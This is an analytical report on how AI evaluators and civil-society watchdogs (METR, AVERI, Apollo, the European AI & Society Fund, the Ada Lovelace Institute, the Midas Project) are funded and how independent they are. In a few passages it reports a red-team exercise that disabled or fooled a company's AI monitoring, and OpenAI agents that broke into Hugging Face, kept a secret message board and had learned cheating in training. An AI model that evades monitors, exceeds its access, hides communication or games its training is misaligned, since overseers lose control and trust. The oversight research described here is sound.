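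Apollo argues that evaluation should grow into a proper industry like older ones, in which evaluators get paid. It presents taking payment as a temporary arrangement until better mechanisms exist. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Such a company can take investment and give its staff shares, so it can compete for researchers in a way METR can't.

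The ban on outcome-based fees deals with the crudest form of pressure but not with repeat business, which gave banks influence over the rating agencies before 2008. If Apollo had five equally large clients and one left after a harsh report, it would lose a fifth of its fees. Apollo's ban on side grants does make the relationship clearer, since readers know that a client has paid only for a particular piece of work.

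AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is closer to METR. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By MINT Research's account, AVERI refuses personal gifts from the developers' executives, whereas METR refuses them from any of the developers' employees.

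AVERI's first big test shows that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company in other ways. In August 2026 it reported on an evaluation of one of Google's smaller Gemini models inside a sealed area of a Google computer, set up so that Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't copy the model. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work. But some of Google's proprietary code stayed closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed the certificate that the sealed area was working properly. AVERI graded the answers, gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. A score was perhaps unnecessary in a trial of a method, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model was.

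Brundage has raised two ways of paying for audits on a larger scale, a common industry fund and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. Both separate payment from the choice of auditor, as Kalkar and colleagues also want. Brundage was most confident that evaluators should have some explicit policy on funding, because those that drift into taking money from the companies they evaluate may also drift into weak standards.

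### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. It also proposed that each frontier AI developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working inside the company. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom bank regulators station in large banks. He said Anthropic would do this at once, whether or not other companies followed.

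METR had been fairly obscure outside the field until the proposal brought it hostile attention. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. On 14 September Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, posted what purported to be an audit of Anthropic's finances and called for a Congressional investigation. Bass (2026) wrote, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." According to Protos, which had not checked Bass's claims, the post drew nearly five million views within days. Two days after the post, Gyges answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No."

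Bass's attack is mostly about money. Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties, but also to its small staff, its free tokens, the money that reaches it indirectly and Anthropic's ability to withdraw its access. Gyges's essay is much better, partly because Gyges makes clear which suspicions lack proof.

METR had already conceded part of the case in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said it had never meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It said people should not think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on those models had been informal pilots, and its priority was to develop methods that any evaluator could use. Gyges complains that METR did not correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. That complaint has some force, because the earlier statement shows that METR knew how easily people took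 it for an auditor and had once corrected them.

### Indirect money

Bass's case rests on Anthropic shares held for the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Bass argued that this philanthropy funds most of METR's circle, so METR would suffer if Anthropic failed. Moskovitz replied that the shares bring "no personal benefit" because the foundation holds all of them.

The donor list on METR's website does not support the word "payroll". It includes neither Moskovitz's foundation nor Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that works with that foundation, although it ends with "many others". Anthropic cannot cancel a grant from Packard or Pew, and both foundations would survive if Anthropic collapsed.

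Gyges found that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient also funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was still part of it.

If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14 percent of it. This part of METR's income seems to fail the strict test of financial independence, because a funder close to Anthropic's investors could decide not to renew it, though METR would survive the loss. It is harder to tell how much of the rest fails, because METR's list of donors doesn't include amounts. Publishing them would answer Bass better than any statement of principle, and would have little downside for METR unless some of its donors prefer privacy.

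A tie of this kind would matter most if it made METR lenient, but Bass's theory gives little way to test that. Bass argues that METR cannot risk damaging Anthropic, and also that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by advertising its models and encouraging rules that suit it. On that view, reassuring and frightening reports both help the company, so it is hard to think of anything METR could publish that Bass would have to count as evidence of independence.

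Some of METR's work fits badly with the theory that it is a publicity machine. It ran a randomised trial which found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. In the spring of 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR published that too and, apparently trying to be accurate, added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

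Bass also pointed to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI and shares funders with METR's circle, as proof that the same funders promote both the problem and the solution. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says that donors do not control its reporting. That reply concerns Tarbell, not METR. Two grantees of the same foundation can be independent of each other, and Bass offers no instance of METR changing a finding.

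### Friends and former colleagues

The charge about personal ties rests on facts that METR had published itself. It wrote in one report that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises this candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm would have to stay out of its audit, and the accountant's managers should not have such a history with the firm's managers either. By that standard, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from all work on Anthropic.

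The most striking connection is Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, whom METR thanked in some of its early work. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Several prominent METR employees also once held senior posts at Coefficient. None of this shows that anyone asked for a favour. But accountants' rules apply even without such evidence, because friends can be lenient without noticing it and the public cannot check.

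METR's best defence is that people with no ties to the industry could not do the job. People learn how a frontier AI developer trains its models by working for one, or by spending years close to people who do. Barnes's career is an example. If METR refused to employ anyone with friends at Anthropic, it would probably have to recruit from outside the San Francisco area and outside the AI safety community, and it already can't find enough people.

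Gyges's proposed remedy avoids this difficulty. METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which seems a good idea and cheap by METR's standards. METR could then send into each company the people with the fewest ties there, which is much less demanding than requiring all 35 employees to have none. METR helped write AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation, so it has presumably thought about where to draw such lines, but they would be more convincing if somebody else held METR to them.

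Staff moving from METR to AI companies may be a greater risk than staff moving the other way. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to impress it that a former employee lacks. METR's high salaries make the move less tempting. Its contracts could also forbid staff to join a company for a year after assessing it. Lawyers and regulators work under such rules, but researchers with other offers might well choose an employer without them, so METR would lose recruits.

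People who come through the same few institutions also tend to think alike. Bass calls the result an "ideological monoculture". Some of METR's main donors have connections with effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on preventing catastrophes from AI. METR says humanity could lose control of AI systems, and it studies that danger rather than, for example, whether a welfare office should use an algorithm at all.

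A shared outlook has not determined METR's findings in advance, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's researchers had not expected AI to be speeding up AI research much. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026. The evidence led METR to publish an estimate of about two times in November, far above what its staff had expected.

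### Thirty-five people

One complaint is that METR is far too small to supervise a company with thousands of employees. Gyges doubts that more than a handful of its staff directly evaluate models, and calls the proposal a fig leaf. METR's website lists 25 people in technical posts, which suggests that this is unfair, although many of them do research unrelated to any one company.

In October 2026 METR placed six employees inside Anthropic. If all six are technical staff, almost a quarter of METR's technical staff now work inside one company. In the previous twelve months METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, and assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It could not put six people into each of those four companies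 without giving up most of its other work.

Tax inspectors examine only a small share of returns, but people are more honest because theirs might be next. Inspectors can choose which returns to examine and demand the papers, whereas a small team inside a large company has to rely on the company's staff to tell it where to look. METR's size therefore makes its dependence on access worse.

Small organisations are also easier to attack. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a developer that shares its most valuable secrets will want to know how a nonprofit of 35 people protects them, and METR has to pay security staff with money that donors may have hoped would fund research.

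### Access on the company's terms

Anthropic's September agreement with METR was for eight weeks and promised access to employees and internal transcripts, according to Protos. More detailed terms followed in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on safety, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

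The rules on publication are the most important part. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on removing narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal, without revealing the removed text. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own demands, including private interviews with staff and timely publication.

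Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is at the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval on much the same terms as METR. Anthropic has said that it may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is finished. An evaluator that hopes to move up has some reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides both who may apply and who is accepted.

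Anthropic had more freedom to redact METR's report of 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data on computing power, training and unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's work. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This project had a separate, older agreement than the embedded team's. METR explains at the head of the report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they rested on anything Anthropic had removed.

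Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, which is what a reader would most want to know. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the removals also limited how METR could express its more detailed estimates, and that METR's researchers disagreed about some of those estimates. METR gave readers a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and told them that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

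Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was describing. McCandlish also wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

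That argument about risk is serious, and METR could hardly dismiss it, since it also wants to avoid a race. But the argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to the removal of any particular passage. A third party bound to secrecy, such as a government institute, could read the full text and say whether the removals were justified. The October terms now give METR the right to protest in public, but this is a weaker safeguard because readers still hear only from the two sides.

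METR's defenders see the November report as evidence that an evaluator can get deep access, publish an important conclusion and disclose that the company had cut much of the material supporting it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, then said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed one of the thresholds in its own safety policy. Employees of a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about that. Critics object that the public received a verdict without the evidence, from a body whose trustworthiness is itself in dispute.

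The report was also an easy test in one respect. McCandlish personally agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and Anthropic was about to go public. News that its models were improving twice as fast was unlikely to frighten investors. A harder test will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic thinks is false or damaging.

A company can limit an inquiry before it starts by agreeing its scope with the investigators, as OpenAI has shown. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Greenblatt, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated for METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' secret message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But according to MINT Research, the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen during training. METR's investigators could have said a good deal about that subject, and OpenAI itself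 wrote that training had reinforced complex cheating in a model that contributed to the incident.

Gyges's last charge, that Anthropic can throw METR out, is therefore correct, and the October terms do not prevent this. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whose authority comes from law. Expelling METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, which would hurt a company that sells itself on safety, but the company decides whether to accept that. The Illinois law that requires yearly audits from 2028 will make it harder for Anthropic to avoid outside scrutiny altogether, but it won't oblige the company to keep METR.

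Losing access could also hurt METR's income. In its report to donors for March to June 2026, METR stressed that it had worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and that this access let it reach firmer conclusions than before. A developer that withdrew METR's access would weaken METR's case to donors for the next $71 million, even though the developer had never given METR money. METR could protect itself by continuing enough work that needs no company's permission, such as measuring publicly available models, and by asking donors now whether they would fund that work alone.

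## The European AI and Society Fund: pooled foundation money and shared expertise

Most European groups that work on AI have far less money than METR. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strength in small numbers*, the largest funder dedicated to the field in Europe is a pooled fund, the European AI & Society Fund. The fund has awarded €13.6 million since it started in 2020, less than a quarter of what donors promised METR in six months of 2026.

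In 2025 the fund supported 60 organisations and 14 individual researchers in 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half work mainly on social or environmental justice, and few resemble METR. AI matters to the justice groups because governments and companies use it on the people they represent. These groups include the European Disability Forum and an alliance of sex workers' organisations.

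### Who pays and who chooses

The European AI & Society Fund lists seventeen partner foundations. Some are European, such as Stiftung Mercator in Germany and the King Baudouin Foundation in Belgium, and others are large American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, which also backed the 2016 push for public interest technologists in the United States. A Dutch lottery foundation has since joined with €1 million. The fund's yearly income has grown from €1.5 million to €5.5 million, and it reports raising €10 million in eighteen months (*18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*).

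Each partner sits on the steering committee, which helps set the fund's strategy, and may join the working groups that select grantees. A staff of about five runs the fund from day to day. When 143 groups applied in 2022, the partners' representatives assessed the applications with advice from five outside experts. They asked 32 groups for a fuller proposal and funded 14, according to *Announcing our 2022 Open Call grantees* (2022), which the fund published under its earlier name, the European AI Fund.

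The foundations therefore keep a good deal of control over who gets money and for what kind of work.

The pool also reduces the influence that a technology company could have over grantees through a donor. Mozilla, for instance, has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. If Google stopped paying, the fund might lose one of its eighteen partners, whereas a watchdog group that relied on Mozilla alone might have to close.

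Foundations join the fund partly to learn. Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation said that taking part had helped Hewlett understand global trends in AI and fit Europe into its grantmaking. A foundation that wants to spend €200,000 a year on AI can hardly hire a specialist to choose grantees, and joining the fund means it doesn't need one.

### What the grants buy

The fund makes four main kinds of grant:

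- Build grants support a group's core work for two years. The fourteen that began in January 2026 range from €77,000 to €200,000.
- Accountability grants pay up to €200,000 for a project of about a year that tries to hold someone responsible for harm done with AI. Friends of the Earth Ireland received €108,000 to work on data centres.
- The Collective Action Fund gives €10,000 to grantees that want to respond together to something sudden. Several groups used it to oppose AI-powered biometric surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary.
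- Learning, development and wellbeing grants of €5,000 pay for such things as training or support for staff under strain.

Only eight of the fourteen current holders of the fund's Build grants are eligible for unrestricted money, according to *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. The other six presumably have to spend theirs on the work they proposed, although *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) cites the Build grants as an example of unrestricted funding.

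The fund awarded €2.4 million in new grants in 2025: €2 million to fifteen accountability projects and €400,000 to ten groups working on how governments apply the EU's AI Act. The total for 2024 was €3.5 million, according to *Our impact in 2024*. The lower 2025 total may not be a cut, because €1.8 million in Build grants started just after the end of the year. Including those grants may also explain why the Centre for Future Generations puts the fund's 2025 contribution at around €4 million. By comparison, the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU, according to a count the centre takes from two campaign groups.

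The fund is shifting its balance of core and project money towards projects. In 2026 it opened a €2 million programme for groups that want to change how the public talks about AI, on three themes the fund had chosen: data centres, jobs, and young people's lives. That is more than it committed to all fourteen Build grants. A group focused on policing can still apply for other money, but it has a reason to take up work on data centres.

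### Long odds and part of a salary

In 2025 the fund received 325 proposals for accountability grants, requesting a total of €46 million. It chose 15, so fewer than one in twenty succeeded, compared with almost one in ten in 2022. Groups that already held core grants were much more likely to succeed. Of the 24 that applied for renewal, 14 (58 percent) got it.

Shared equally, €1.8 million gives each of the fourteen about €129,000 over two years, or €64,000 a year. In *Strengthening technical expertise in civil society in Europe*, a call for a researcher used to technical subjects, the fund offered up to €13,500 for about twenty days, or about €675 a day. At that rate, a year of 220 working days costs €148,500. The average Build grant would pay for 95 days a year, and the largest, €100,000 a year for the Enforce unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), would pay for 148.

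Freelance rates overstate the cost of an employee, and salaries vary widely across Europe. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group that had relied entirely on volunteers, planned in 2022 to employ a full-time director for AI on a grant of €54,000 a year. The European Disability Forum now has a full-time AI policy officer thanks to the fund. So an average grant can pay for a policy specialist, or perhaps a junior technologist where wages are modest. It would cover roughly a seventh of the highest salary METR advertised in 2026.

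Losing applicants also spend time on their proposals. If each of the 325 proposals took five days to write, and a day's work is worth €675, the applicants together spent about €1.1 million worth of labour competing for €2 million. The 2022 call required less work from applicants, because only 32 of 143 groups had to write a full proposal. But an open call reaches groups that a funder would never have thought to invite, and the fund learned a lot from the proposals.

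The Fund set out its findings in *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use*. Social justice groups submitted 74 percent of the proposals. Only 44 percent of proposals mentioned a legal framework, and most proposed softer measures such as new ethics frameworks or raising awareness. Most dealt with governments' use of AI. Applicants were confident about identifying breaches of rights by public authorities, but less able to explain what harm generative AI does to society or how to challenge it. Only 7 percent of proposals looked at how to challenge the dominance of the big technology companies.

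This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that European civil society will scrutinise frontier AI developers. The fund had only limited room to choose differently, since it can select only from the proposals it receives. One group it did fund is AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of large platforms. AI Forensics is using €160,000 to request data from the companies under a provision for researchers in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

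### Sharing experts

The fund can't pay for an engineer at every group, so it tries to share expertise among them. When the European Commission proposed in 2025 to "simplify" the EU's digital laws, the fund paid an independent legal academic to work out which safeguards were at risk, and its grantees brought the analysis to their meetings with officials. One such study can serve sixty groups without any of them having to employ a specialist lawyer.

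The fund also runs a "community of practice", in which recipients of accountability grants compare methods. In *How the AI accountability Community of Practice helps collectively shape the direction*, the fund passes on legal advice from one meeting that a small migrants' group might take months to work out alone. People harmed by an AI system should seek redress under the EU's data protection law where they can, because that law gives them a right to compensation. Under the AI Act they can ask for an explanation and complain to an authority, but the authority has no duty to deal with the complaint.

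The fund could also share technologists among the groups. The €900,000 a year that it spends on Build grants would pay for six at the freelance rate, and they could work for all fourteen groups in turn. But the groups would then have no core money for their own staff, and technologists who belonged to none of the groups would be even more isolated than those at the Center for Democracy and Technology were before it moved them out of their separate team. The present arrangement of modest core grants and some shared advice looks sensible for groups that mainly need policy capacity. It is much less suited to testing AI models.

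### What the first grantees reported

The fund's first round gave €1.55 million to sixteen organisations for 12 to 18 months, according to the King Baudouin Foundation. In April 2023 all sixteen reported what they had done with the money, and the fund's *Impact report* (2023) summarises their responses.

Every group said the grant had allowed it to add staff or skills for work on AI. ICCL hired a technology fellow who, it reported, gave legislators expertise they could not find outside the industry. ICCL also pointed out technical errors in the Commission's instructions to the bodies that write AI standards. The errors could have allowed misleading measures of a system's performance, and the Commission corrected them. Moje Państwo, a Polish group, hired an AI analyst who helped it comment on several European laws. The European Network Against Racism hired an advocacy and AI officer. Health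 Action International, which had no earlier record on AI, learned to judge the claims that medical device makers were putting to legislators.

These groups were reporting to the foundations that would decide on their next grant, so they had no reason to report a bad hire, and the summary doesn't mention one. The fund also credits its grantees with improving the AI Act, but that claim needs better evidence than the grantees' own reports. Claims about new staff are easier to believe, because whether a group employs a technology fellow can be checked directly.

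The grantees spoke more frankly about the fund's procedures in a part of the report where they were not named. One said it had to scale down its plans considerably because it received half of what it had asked for. Small organisations found it a burden to attend so many of the fund's events. Several grantees worried about how established groups would survive as new ones entered the field. The European AI Fund had already named recruiting people with expertise as a difficulty in an earlier summary of the same grants.

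Five months after these reports, the fund published *Making the AI Act work* (2023), which was less cheerful. The fund had surveyed groups that took part in debates over the Act. Only one of the nine that replied thought it had the internal capacity or skills it needed for the next stage, when governments would begin to enforce the law. The sample is tiny, but the two findings are compatible, because a policy officer can argue for a ban on facial recognition without being able to check whether a particular camera system breaks it.

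Some later grantees have used small grants to good effect. Civio, a Spanish group, spent years trying to examine BOSCO, the software that decides who qualifies for help with electricity bills. It won in the Supreme Court, and in a testimonial on the fund's *About Us* page, its director, David Cabo, credits the fund with helping it pursue the case to the end. Civio's 2022 grant was €60,000 over two years. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that advises on fairness in algorithms, used its grant to hire more full-time employees and later led work on a national technical standard.

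### Burnout

New staff haven't made the workload manageable. The first grantees told the fund that laws were long and unpredictable and needed constant attention, and that unplanned work to counter industry lobbying disrupted their plans. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, found that its policy experts had to spend more time on the AI Act than it had budgeted.

A record 29 grantees asked for the €5,000 learning and wellbeing grants in 2025. The fund takes this as a sign of how hard the climate has become for public interest groups, which face surveillance, online attacks and, in a few cases, office raids. The number is less clear evidence than the fund suggests, because only about six requests, or one in five, concerned individual wellbeing at work. The others may show only that more groups knew the grants existed.

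Still, it is worrying that six groups in a field this small asked for help with mental health or team culture. The €5,000 grant can pay for counselling or a few days away together, but it covers only about seven days of a researcher's time at the fund's own rate, too little for a colleague to take over some of the work. It also doesn't relieve the anxiety of having a contract that ends with a two-year grant. Adding money to each Build grant to cover for sick and exhausted staff would probably help more, though the fund would then have to support fewer groups.

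### *Closing the expertise gap*

In February 2026 the fund and Civitates, a pooled fund for democracy in Europe, published *Closing the expertise gap*, a study of how civil society could gain the technical skills to scrutinise companies' technology. The study did not cover help with groups' own computers.

Under the call for a researcher, the person hired was to read the existing literature, interview people from civil society, technology, philanthropy, regulators and policymaking, and then test draft recommendations on the people who would have to act on them. Twenty days is very little time for this. The call also listed the obstacles the funders already suspected, including lack of money, dull projects, poor career prospects and recruitment by technology companies. A researcher given such a list may well confirm it, though interviews in the United States by Knodel and colleagues and by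 Chambers found many of the same obstacles.

*Bridging the Tech Funding Gap*, by Civitates, mainly argues that the EU wrote its rules for platforms and AI assuming that civil society would investigate and gather evidence for regulators, but did not arrange funding for this work. It illustrates the value of such work with three cases. Amnesty International showed in 2021 that the algorithm the Dutch tax authorities used to look for benefit fraud included racial profiling. Reversing.works found in 2024 that the delivery company Glovo was tracking its couriers outside working hours and keeping hidden scores on them. AI Forensics documented the sexualised images produced by Grok in 2026.

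These strong examples show what skilled groups can do, but they are little evidence of how many groups could learn to do it. All three organisations won accountability grants from the fund in 2025, after two of them had made the discoveries that Civitates describes. The fund was therefore backing groups with proven skills, which is a reasonable use of scarce money but does not close the gap in skills between groups.

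The study recommends that foundations copy successful American initiatives and pay for coalitions of technologists and civil-society groups. It also recommends that the groups make better use of the training their funders already offer and become places where technologists can thrive, and that technologists offer their skills. The two funds' most important recommendation is that the EU provide flexible, long-term money from its next seven-year budget and pass on some of what it collects from platforms.

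### Money from the platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, and it can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The fees are regular, but the law ties them to the cost of supervision, so sharing them with civil society would probably require a change in the rules. Fines are irregular and companies contest them in court, but they can be large. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, a twentieth of which would exceed the European AI & Society Fund's annual income.

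This money would meet the strict test of financial independence better than most donations. A company can't withdraw a compulsory fee because a watchdog group has annoyed it, and it has no say in who receives the money. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory levy on AI companies to pay for evaluators for much the same reason. Unlike their levy, a share of the platform fees could also support groups that campaign or sue.

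The difficulty is that the Commission or a national government would be funding European groups that spend much of their time criticising both. Most of the 325 proposals concerned abuse of AI by governments, and several of the fund's grantees are now fighting the Commission's plan to loosen its own digital laws. A group could lose its public money for such work, or tone the work down to avoid that risk, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had held back. Public funding has already caused a similar dispute in environmental policy, where conservative members of the European Parliament accused the Commission in 2025 of paying groups to lobby for its own policies.

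If groups received money whenever the Commission fined a platform, the platform's lawyers would say that the groups providing evidence had a stake in the verdict. The EU could avoid this by paying fines into a fund with a fixed budget for several years, so that no group's income depended on a particular case. An independent panel with no officials from the departments that the groups lobby could choose the grantees. Foundations would still have to pay for lawsuits against the EU.

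Public money given at arm's length need not make a group timid. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how AI affects society, says in *Our funders* that its funders support its independence from government. They include the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which distributes British government money for research. But the council's money is only a supplement, and most of the institute's financial security comes from a single private foundation.

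### The Ada Lovelace Institute: one foundation instead of eighteen

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity founded in 1943, set up the institute in 2018 with a commitment of £5 million, and still hosts it and is its main funder. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2026) put spending on the institute at £2.9 million (about €3.3 million) in 2025, more than the European AI & Society Fund awarded in total new grants that year. The original commitment would have lasted less than two years at that rate, so Nuffield has gone well beyond it.

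Steady support lets a group study one subject for years. In 2025 the institute published two briefings that drew on six years of research into AI in the public sector. One summarised more than thirty reports, and the institute later presented its findings to officials and committees. A group that had to win a new project grant every year could have written some of those reports, but it would have had trouble keeping the same people on the subject long enough to compare the reports.

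Nuffield's support has conditions as well. Its centres work within the foundation's strategy, which it revised in 2025. That year the institute and Nuffield together reviewed the use of AI in schools, and education is one of Nuffield's oldest interests. The subject deserved a review, since the review found that schools were adopting AI with little governance or evaluation. But an institute inside a foundation will naturally look first at questions the foundation already cares about. It is hard to know whether the institute would publish something that embarrassed Nuffield, since the occasion may never arise.

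The institute depends very heavily on Nuffield. If Nuffield's trustees decided that AI was no longer a priority, the institute's smaller grants could not save it. There is no sign that they will. Nuffield names AI as one of the areas that will guide its work, and its spending on its three centres rose slightly, from £6.1 million in 2024 to £6.3 million in 2025. Another of the centres, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, is funded in a way that falls between a single donor and a large pool. Nuffield, the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council each pay a third of its costs, which were £2 million in 2025. Losing one of the three would hurt the council badly but leave it two-thirds of its income.

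The fund also supports the institute with a two-year Build grant of €80,000 for its work in Brussels, according to the fund's *Grantee Database*. The grant adds only a little more than 1 percent to the institute's budget. The institute could easily survive losing the grant, but Homo Digitalis would find it much harder to lose one because it began employing people with the fund's money.

The single-donor model has been safer for an organisation that already has a committed foundation. Nuffield has supported the institute continuously since 2018, while the fund ended its support for ten of its 24 core grantees in one round. But few groups can choose that model, because few foundations want to create and keep an institute. The fund reaches sixty organisations for less than twice what the institute spends, and most of them would never have attracted a foundation of their own.

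The pool has also been more stable for its donors than for its grantees. Nine of the ten foundations that backed the first round are still partners. Only six of the sixteen groups in that round hold a current Build grant, and Moje Państwo, which hired the AI analyst, does not. Some of the other ten may have found support elsewhere, and refusing renewals lets the fund support new groups. Of the six groups that first joined in 2022 and now have a Build grant, three received more this time and three received less.

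Since the partners have stayed so long, the fund could probably afford to promise its strongest grantees more than two years. Its strategy runs from 2026 to 2030, but the core grants it made at the start of that period end in January 2028. One of the fourteen groups hiring a technologist in the summer of 2026 could count on the fund's money for about eighteen months of the post.

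## The Midas Project: a very small watchdog under subpoena

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, began with less money than the smallest core grant the European fund now makes. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 after working for The Humane League, an animal-welfare group. Late that year, it told potential donors on Manifund, a fundraising site, that Johnston was its only full-time employee. By its account, it had run since the summer on less than $25,000, about a twentieth of the top salary METR advertised in 2026.

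With this money and some volunteers, Johnston had set up software to track changes in AI safety policies, helped lead a petition against OpenAI and built a website for online activism with about 60 users. He had also pressed a start-up that makes AI coding tools to test its models for dangerous abilities. The company published an acceptable use policy, much less than he had asked for. Johnston admitted to donors that the group had no strong record of changing what companies do, and said he would consider closing it or changing its approach if that continued.

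Johnston was trying to raise another $119,000, and thought $30,000 of it would pay for a second full-time employee. Midas's largest institutional grant so far was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on extreme risks. Johnston had heard that other institutions found the group hard to support because its adversarial work carried too much legal and reputational risk. Midas was later subpoenaed.

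### Work that needs no access to models

Johnston explains in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* that his approach comes from the animal movement. Animal-welfare campaigners get food companies to make public promises, for example about caged hens, and then check whether the companies keep them. The same approach can be used with AI companies, which have also made many promises.

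At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt policies for testing their most advanced models against "red line" risks by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of them had not publicly met every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. The announcement quotes a programme manager, Jimmy Pham, so Johnston evidently had some help, although journalists still described him as the sole employee in October 2025.

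To grade the companies, someone had to find each policy, compare it with the wording of the pledge and be ready to defend the result. This takes patience and some knowledge of how AI companies test for risk, but no computing power or permission. Readers who doubt a grade can check the same documents, so they don't need to trust Midas very much, unlike readers of METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic. But Midas can grade only what a company publishes, so a company with an excellent policy that its engineers ignore would score well.

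Producing "The OpenAI Files" required a reporter's skills. Midas published the 50-page report in June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, another American watchdog. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and was trying to restructure as a more conventional business. The report collected evidence about the company's leaders, its safety record and the effects of the restructuring. It draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Some described confidentiality agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

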